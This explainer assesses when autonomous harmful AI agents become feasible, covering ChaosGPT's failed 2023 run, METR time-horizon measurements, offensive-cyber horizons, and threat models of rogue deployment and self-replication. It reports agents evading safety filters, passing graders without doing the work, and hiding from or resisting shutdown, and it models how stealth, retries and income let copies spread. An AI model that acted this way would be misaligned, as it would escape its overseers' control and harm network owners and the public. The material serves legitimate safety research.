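# Capability thresholds and the feasibility of autonomous harmful AI agents

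## What an autonomous harmful agent is, and what ChaosGPT could not do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An autonomous harmful agent does serious damage in this way, for example by breaking into computer networks or running frauds. A person may have given it a harmful goal, or it may be acting against its operators' wishes. How dangerous it is depends largely on what its model can do.

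ChaosGPT was an early and much-discussed attempt to build an autonomous harmful agent on purpose. A developer put it online in April 2023 and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It ran some web searches and posted a few tweets.

### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a small Edinburgh software company, published on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). A chatbot answers one message and waits for the next, whereas Auto-GPT takes a general goal and has a language model break it into smaller tasks. It then carries out a task, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. Users normally had to approve each action. Auto-GPT also had a "continuous" mode without approvals, but its instructions advised against using it because the program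 might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised.

The developer of ChaosGPT turned continuous mode on. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* lists the agent's goals, which included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. A video of about 25 minutes, posted on 5 April, shows the run. According to Futurism, the agent first planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into a long-term strategy. The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device from 1961. The agent then started a helper agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, to do more research on weapons. The helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, which had no effect, and then went back to searching Google.

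When Vice wrote about ChaosGPT, the project's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Its video reached more people, with over 119,000 views in a week according to Know Your Meme. A few days later, the account began posting appeals to internet personalities to join its cause.

It is unclear which model ChaosGPT used, because sources disagree. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies it as GPT-3.5. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, writes that the developer used GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, then about a month old. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions only a modified Auto-GPT and OpenAI's official service. Auto-GPT could run on either model, because Richards had designed it for GPT-4 but included an option for people who only had access to GPT-3.5.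 The helper agent did run on GPT-3.5, which may have caused the confusion.

With either model, the agent was far from achieving its goal. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. A developer commenting at the time in a thread about ChaosGPT on OpenAI's community forum thought it had probably stopped when somebody switched the laptop off. The developer added that it had no advantage over an ordinary hacker in getting past a password and was closer to a troll bot than to a hacker.

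### The parts of an agent

To run ChaosGPT, its developer needed a model, a harness, tools, computing power and a goal. The model is the trained network that produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that runs it in a loop, stores its memory and connects it to tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the software that gives the model access to particular tools. ChaosGPT's tools let it browse the web, read and save files, run code and message other agents. OpenAI's servers provided nearly all the computing power, and a laptop was enough for the rest. The goal was a few lines of text.

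Whether ChaosGPT counts as an "agent" depends on the definition, and there is no settled one. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, uses loose criteria: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, it affects the world with little human mediation, and it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective. ChaosGPT fits that description reasonably well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent makes plans and also performs tasks "adaptively", through many steps whose outcomes are uncertain. ChaosGPT fits this one less well, because it made plans but responded to a failed plan by running another search.

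So the goal and the harness were both available for free in the spring of 2023, but the model lacked the necessary ability. An experiment from that June comes close to isolating the effect of model ability. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested four models in an Auto-GPT harness. The models had to do household chores in a text game called ALFWorld, such as heating a mug and putting it on a countertop, and buy products that matched a description in a simulated online shop.

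| Model in the Auto-GPT harness | Household game, 134 games | Online shop, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% |
| Claude | 8.2% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

The harness and the tools stayed the same, so the differences must come mostly from the models. Vicuna scored nothing in the shop because it could not write its replies in the format the harness required. The tests were small, and Yang and colleagues suspected the weaker models would have done better with more worked examples. Still, 65 games against 10 or 11 is a large gap. Even the best model available failed at half of the household chores, in a game where nobody was trying to stop it.

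The harness was also part of the problem, since a clumsy one can keep a model from using abilities it already has. *GAIA* (2023) tests assistants on 466 questions that require them to browse, read files and combine what they find. People answered 92% of the questions correctly. On the easier ones, GPT-4 inside Auto-GPT did worse than GPT-4 with no tools, possibly because of the way Auto-GPT called the model.

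Later results on the same benchmark suggest that, among competent harnesses, the model usually matters more than the harness. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one harness and 49.7% in another, a difference of less than a point. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the second harness, about fifteen points higher than GPT-4.1. The comparison is imperfect, since Claude Opus 4 ran on a high reasoning setting in the second harness and scored only 57.6% in the first.

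The models of 2023 and 2024 could not join steps together. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on twelve tasks that involved acquiring resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that this later model completed none of the full tasks in 100 trials of a similar test, though it completed individual substeps in most runs. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who read the transcripts found that the agent had set up something that looked right and did not do the job.

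Small models still have this trouble. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) tested intrusion software that runs on small language models. The model could suggest a plausible next step but could not keep a long sequence of steps coherent. When told that an approach had failed, it often issued the same command again in different words. The researchers conclude that the main limit at present is the model's reasoning rather than the software around it, which was more or less ChaosGPT's problem three years earlier.

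ChaosGPT's limits no longer describe the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It puts GPT-4 at about four minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models were also getting harder to measure.

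### Closed and open-weight models

ChaosGPT depended on a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's service. The developer of such a model charges for every call and can monitor the traffic and close the account. Kahn noted that the Auto-GPT programs were free to download but the calls to OpenAI were not. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate risk from these programs was that they would accidentally run up a large bill.

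An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, are free for anyone to download. The Singapore Consensus points out that users can then run the model on their own machines and modify it without restriction. They don't need an account that a company could close. In April 2023 this option was of little use to a would-be attacker. Vicuna, the model that scored zero in Yang and colleagues' test, was open-weight. But the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that agents might in future run on free models as capable as GPT-4 was then, and no company could cut off a user's access to a harmful agent of that kind.

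### Capability and propensity

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. Propensity is what the system tends to do, out of the things it is able to do.

In the ChaosGPT video, the main agent was instructed to play a destructive and power-hungry character and complied, while the helper agent refused. The two agents ran in the same program but differed in propensity, at least partly because they had different instructions. Their capabilities did not differ in any way that mattered, since neither could have obtained a weapon.

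Much of what developers do to make models safe, such as training them to refuse harmful requests, reduces their propensity to cause harm. This helps, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes ChaosGPT as a case where a project got round the model's safety filters, and a person who holds a model's weights can retrain it. Low propensity is therefore a rather weak protection against someone determined to misuse an agent, and a lack of ability is a stronger one.

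It is hard to know what a model cannot do. The International AI Safety Report warns that test results depend heavily on which examples the testers choose, and that testers get a more reliable picture when they try to draw out a model's best performance through better instructions, software and further training. A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task with the help it was given. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues expected that further training, even for some other purpose, would turn the models they had tested into substantially more competent agents.

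### Agents that people deploy, and agents that act on their own

The role of propensity depends on where the harmful goal comes from. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people deliberately deploy to spread from agents that spread on their own initiative.

ChaosGPT is an example of deliberate deployment, which can cause harm even if nothing went wrong in the model's training. It requires only a person who wants the harm, and among a very large number of users there will be one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* made this point in April 2023, using the term "unilateralist's curse" to describe how one person's request is enough once an AI can cause severe harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and AI, calls demonstrations like ChaosGPT "impotent" and draws the same lesson. The absence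 of a motive therefore gives no lasting protection, and the argument has to be about what AI can do and who has access to it.

An agent that acts against its operators also needs the propensity to do so, and it probably needs more ability than an agent with a person's help. A person who deploys an agent can pay its bills, restart it after a crash and correct its mistakes. An agent on its own lacks that help, and its operators may be trying to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats long autonomous operation and persistence in the face of shutdown as likely requirements for loss of control. It judged in February 2026 that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long, because they reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. However, an agent that a company already operates starts out with computing power, access to internal systems and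 perhaps a better model than the public can use, all of which an outsider would have to obtain.

### Feasibility and thresholds

A harm is feasible for an agent when four conditions hold together. The model must be able to complete the task. Someone, or the agent itself, must have access to a version of the model that will do the work. There must be enough money or computing power to keep it running. And the target must not stop it. OpenAI made a similar point about resources in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It explained that outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could replicate and acquire resources because a system that cannot secure the minimum it needs will not reach its goal.

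An agent must meet all four conditions to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of meeting each one. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the earlier ones. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If its chance of meeting one condition is close to zero, its overall chance is also close to zero, however high the other three are. ChaosGPT had almost no chance of meeting the ability condition. It had access and a little money, and no target ever had to defend itself.

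The conditions affect one another, though. A capable agent might earn or steal the money it lacks, and money buys more attempts, which partly make up for a low success rate. Feasibility also depends on the harm. ChaosGPT, for example, met every condition for posting unpleasant tweets.

Writers use the term "capability threshold" in two senses. Sometimes it means how much ability an agent needs to do a task. Nobody chooses that level, and researchers can only estimate it. It can still change, for example when defenders strengthen the target. At other times, the term means a line that a company or legislature sets in a rule, such as a score at which a developer must protect its model better. The company or legislature can change that line later.

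A model's test results may not match what it can do in the real world. Suppose a company promises stronger security once a model passes half of the tasks in some test. A model might reach that threshold and still be useless against a real network that people are monitoring. Another might fail because the testers gave up too early, then succeed for a more patient user. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their 2023 tests. Their agents failed nearly all of the difficult tasks, but the researchers did not think the results could rule out agents succeeding in the near future.

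## Why long tasks create capability thresholds

Breaking into a company's network or running a fraud takes many steps, and an agent can get most of them right and still fail, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's replication test. This is largely because the chances of success at each step multiply, so a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failing the whole task. For the same reason, a model that gets slightly better at each step can, within a short time, go from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it.

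### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps the agent can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
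| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When an agent's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its score on single-step tests rises by four points, but its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%. A further improvement to 99.9% matters most for longer tasks, raising the chance of completing 500 steps from under 1% to 61%.

The last column is inversely proportional to the error rate, so an agent with half the error rate can handle tasks about twice as long. If developers cut the error rate by the same fraction every year, the length of the tasks their models can complete grows exponentially.

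Real agents also correct some of their mistakes. A program that fails to run produces an error message, and a capable model reads it and tries something else. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step fails permanently is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors has an effective reliability of 99% per step, so it completes 61% of 50-step tasks instead of 8%. The small models in *Tiny Enough to Break In* repaired very few of their errors.

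Repairing errors takes extra time and money, and some errors are permanent. For example, an agent cannot undo deleting the only copy of a file or setting off an alarm.

The steps are not independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start will get many later steps wrong, and an agent that lacks one necessary skill will fail at the same point in every run.

### Repeated attempts

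An attacker whose agent fails can run it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with an 8% chance per attempt has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in thirty. A model that usually fails a single attempt could therefore be dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can run it many times.

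But repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which was around the limit of its ability. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, ten attempts at every task would complete about 67% of all the tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, the figure would be 99.9%.

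Retrying also requires that failures use few resources and go unnoticed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of alerting the target, which then shuts the agent out permanently. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught will succeed with probability p / (p + d(1 − p)). With p at 8%, the agent is certain to succeed eventually if the target never notices a failure. If the target notices one failure in ten, the agent's chance of success falls to 47%, and if the target notices half of them, it falls to 15%.

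Retries therefore help most when there are many interchangeable targets, as in a fraud aimed at thousands of people, and much less against one well-monitored network. METR makes a related distinction when it defines a long task. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits easily between many agents. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

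### How METR measures the length of tasks

The steps in a real task are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

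The first stage is to time people on the tasks. The January 2026 version of METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all can be scored automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a few very slow people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings and that METR relied on an expert's estimate for these.

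Next, each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

METR then fits a curve to the results. It assumes that a model completes a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1. It should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

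The success rate an attacker needs depends on the harm. The same model would complete a 36-hour task one time in ten, which might be enough for an attacker who can easily retry many times. An attacker who needed 99% reliability could use it only for tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

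The curve also provides a check on the p^n model. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only a little over one hour. It fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for it. But part of the gap comes from the shape of the curve. When METR refitted it as though Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two, which is closer to what a constant risk would give.

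### The trend since 2019

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the longest 50% horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time has been 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table below gives METR's estimates for some leading models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
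| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures down to Opus 4.5 are from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had modestly inflated the horizons of recent models, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

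The pace surprised people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) reports that in January her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

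The newest figures are from November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with a new set of tasks, including some that take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, the upper end of Cotra's range.

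### Why the best models are hard to measure

The January set had too few long tasks to measure the models of 2026 well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the set gives little evidence of where its limit is. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR added its warning about figures above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated within weeks of its introduction.

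Because there are so few long tasks, small choices about which ones to include can change a model's estimated horizon considerably. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left those out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed its high scores on a handful of machine-learning problems. Other models' horizons changed much less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores were legitimate.

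The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

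METR's horizon estimates may also be too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. Including them makes the tasks look harder and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon. It remains untested whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

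A doubling of the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans need over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range. The later increase, from one hour to a working week, is more impressive because it was above that range.

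### Time horizons for hacking

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary technical work. A horizon measured on offensive cybersecurity tasks is more relevant to harmful agents, and the non-profit Lyptus Research used METR's method to measure one in 2026. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, the researchers combined seven existing collections of tasks with 291 tasks of their own. Ten offensive security professionals helped set the completion times. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

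The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time for these capabilities of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The two best models had 50% horizons of a little over three hours, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a professional that long. They had a limit of two million tokens per task, where a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

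agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it retried the tasks it had failed with a budget of ten million tokens. A larger budget gives an agent more room to notice errors and work around them, as in the repair arithmetic above. But the model retried only the failed tasks, so its score could not fall, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

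The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with its own estimates of cyber horizons. It limits agents to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the results therefore understate what the agents can do. In a separate experiment on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, AISI allowed agents up to 100 million tokens and found that their performance would probably still have improved with more. AISI's longest horizon estimates also depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

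These horizons are also sensitive to how researchers time the tasks. An earlier attempt to apply METR's method to hacking, described in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), gave the best models of June 2025 a horizon of six minutes. At a doubling time of five or six months, that would have grown to perhaps 20 minutes by early 2026, far short of three hours. Some of the difference may be real progress, since the newest models were above the Lyptus trend, but most of it probably comes from the method. The earlier work gave each model a single attempt, and its human times relied heavily on AI assistance instead of timings of professionals. All of its longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

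For a would-be attacker, then, "three hours" is a rough figure. It depends on the choice of tasks and on the budget, which becomes easier to afford as prices fall. The tasks also don't show whether the agent could do the same work on a network whose owners are looking for intruders.

### Are the jumps real?

The jump in the p^n table comes from scoring the whole task as a pass or a fail. The success rate on single steps changes gradually. One could conclude that capability thresholds result from how testers score tasks.

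Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale for AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A small increase in a score may therefore reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. Scores can rank models, but they cannot show how much better one model is than another. If Lewis is right, it makes little sense to ask whether ability in general has jumped.

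It still makes sense to ask about thresholds for a particular harm, because some real-world outcomes are also pass or fail. A thief who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to steal a file does not get the file. Lewis notes that for some goals, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Other harms come in degrees. A fraudster who deceives half as many people still makes about half as much money. Thresholds should therefore be sharper for the theft than for the fraud.

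METR's results show both patterns. Averaged over many tasks, success rises gradually. On the curve from the earlier example, a model needs a four-hour horizon to complete 20% of 16-hour tasks and a 64-hour horizon to complete 80% of them. Going from four hours to 64 takes four doublings, or 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

Success rates on individual tasks can change much faster. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR compared them on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. On a task to train a small chat model by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. On another, to find a formula that fit some data, it rose from 0% to 83%. On a third, it stayed at 0%. This is weak evidence because there were only six such tasks, with a few runs of each, but averaging is unlikely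 to explain a change from 0% to 100% on a single task.

The owner of a single network could therefore face roughly the same threat for years and then a much greater one after a single model release. Across a whole economy, where some targets are much harder to attack than others, the damage should rise more gradually.

Tests that score only whole tasks also give little warning of a capability threshold. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each step of a 50-step task has a 60% chance of failing all of 100 trials, so it could easily get the same score of zero as an agent with no ability at all. Testing the individual steps would show the difference. GPT-4o, for example, scored zero on the full tasks, but its results on substeps gave more information about its ability.

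### Uneven skills

So far we have treated all steps alike, but models are much better at some kinds of work than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a mild example from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra has Epoch's highest score in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The gaps are wider in the skills that a hidden attacker needs. In early 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, making code run faster and finding vulnerabilities.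 They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth, and predicting what an opponent will notice and how it will react.

Training probably explains some of this. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes this point about choosing a research direction. The point seems to apply to stealth too, since it is hard to check whether a skilled defender would have noticed something.

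When an agent's code fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again. But it may get no signal when a defender notices it, and then it cannot repair the mistake. The simple p^n formula, which assumes that mistakes are never repaired, therefore describes staying hidden better than it describes writing software.

A few unreliable steps can determine whether a long task succeeds. Suppose an operation has 45 routine technical steps, each with 99.9% reliability, and five steps that must evade a watchful defender, each with 80% reliability. The agent succeeds about 31% of the time. Perfect technical work would raise that only to 33%, whereas raising the reliability of the five difficult steps to 95% would raise it to 74%. This agent would therefore benefit much more from a modest improvement in stealth than from further progress in coding alone.

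The gap in judgment was still there in November. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

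Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues on similar grounds that the well-known trend lines greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison uses extrapolations from a separate index, not METR's direct measurements, so it is mainly an argument against extending the trend lines. It is also consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

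How reassuring this is depends on the harm. An attacker choosing among thousands of badly defended systems needs little stealth and no research taste, and finding vulnerabilities is one of the things agents do best. An agent that has to stay hidden while a capable organisation searches for it needs the skills that were weakest. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies were plausibly able to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

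## Can an agent copy itself and stay running?

METR considered rogue agents inside a single company, running on machines the company owns, and concluded that they could not survive a serious effort to shut them down. An agent with working copies on other people's machines would be harder to stop. In autonomous replication, an agent obtains computing resources and sets up working copies of itself without human help. Models can now do this in simplified tests, but no published test has shown an agent doing it against real defences and keeping its copies running for long.

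### Why replication counts as a threshold

An operator who loses control of one agent can switch off the machine it runs on, but that no longer works once the agent has copies on machines with different owners. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, writes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication lets AI systems operate beyond human oversight, whereas other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks.

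Defenders can eliminate the agent without finding every copy at once if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Suppose that, on average, each copy produces a new one every two days and defenders find and remove each copy after four days. The population then doubles about every three days. If defenders cut the average removal time to less than two days, the population dies out.

Chance matters most at the start, when there are few copies. In this example, a single copy's line has a 50% chance of dying out, because defenders may find the copy before it reproduces. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Responding early is therefore much more effective than responding late. The example treats copies as independent, which favours the agent. If all the copies depend on the same software flaw or payment service, one fix could stop them all from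 spreading.

METR's 2023 tests used a broader concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also requires the agent to cope with changing circumstances. Kinniment and colleagues asked whether an agent could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. They did not require the agent to steal its own weights from its developer, since it might already have access to them. They worried that the risk from a system is much harder to bound once many copies exist outside human control. The copies could pay for more copies, faster computation or further training, and even fairly crude attacks could do significant harm if enough copies carried them out.

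An agent's ability to copy itself and stay running depends heavily on whether its model's weights are available. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy only the software around the model, so if the developer turns off its servers, the original and all its copies stop. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy the whole model as well.

*Personality Self-Replicators* discusses an intermediate case, in which agents copy only the small text files containing their instructions and memories. These files are much easier to move than a model's weights, which can exceed 100 gigabytes, but the agents still depend on someone else to run the model.

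### Income, computing power and shutdown

In November 2024, METR published a threat model called "rogue replication". Palisade summarises it as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent needs an income or another source of computing power, and must keep its copies running while people try to stop them.

Segerie (2024) gives a simple version of the income condition in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post that started a long debate. If a suitable chip costs $1 an hour to rent, an agent meets the condition by earning $1 an hour, continuously and without help. The number of copies can then grow exponentially for a while, though Segerie expected it to level off eventually.

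How fast the agents multiply depends on how much more each copy earns than its rent of $1 an hour. Suppose a copy earns $1.10 an hour and needs $24, a day's rent, to start another. It saves 10 cents an hour, so it takes ten days to pay for its first copy, and a large population would double about once a week. A copy that earns 90 cents an hour eventually runs out of money.

The guess of $1 an hour was reasonable for Palisade's smaller test models, which run on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The largest models need many such chips, so their copies would have to earn much more to cover the rent.

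An agent with money could probably obtain some computing power. Suitable chips are for sale or rent in many countries, and some sellers do little to vet buyers. Governments and cloud companies could more easily limit how much computing power the agent gets than prevent it from getting any, because large purchases attract attention. An agent might also break into other people's machines, which requires no income but does require hacking skills and targets with the right hardware.

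Resistance to shutdown is the hardest of these to test. To resist shutdown, an agent must go undetected for weeks or months, which requires stealth and judgment, the abilities METR found weakest in its early 2026 assessment. A larger operation is also easier to notice.

Segerie thought the danger was greatest for agents that could adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if such an agent got loose. He reasoned that, as in evolution, copies that are better at surviving become more common, and so do whatever goals help them survive. He was much less worried about early versions, which might be "very dumb" and easy to stop if they caused enough disruption. In May 2024 he guessed that capable versions were between six months and five years away.

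### Objections to the threat model

Several people who replied to Segerie doubted that replication deserved so much attention. One argued that rogue agents would operate on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading detection. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the models at leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would have to deceive law enforcement as well. The commenter thought a superintelligent system could do all this, but a system of roughly human ability could not.

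This objection is a strong argument that rogue agents would not take over, but a weaker argument that they would not persist. Computer viruses and criminal groups survive for years without keeping up with the best-funded companies, and a few thousand agents running frauds would not need the best model. Rogue agents could also switch to better open-weight models as developers release them, though an agent that replaces its model may end up with different goals.

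Another reply was that companies will run similar agents legally and at a profit before any agent can support itself. Competition among these companies will push the price of AI work close to the cost of the computing power it uses, leaving rogue agents almost no margin. In the example above, if agents earned 20 cents less per hour, a population that had been doubling every week would go bankrupt.

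The competition argument applies to honest work, but not to theft or extortion, where legal companies do not compete, or to agents that use stolen computing power. It therefore suggests that rogue agents would have to turn to crime to support themselves, which would give banks and police more reason to look for them.

People also disagreed about how much damage replication would cause. One person thought it could wreck the internet, compromising devices everywhere and causing banks to collapse, but did not think it would lead directly to an overall loss of control unless robots were also widespread. Another pointed out that while rogue agents were struggling to stay running, companies would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them for highly sensitive work such as improving AI.

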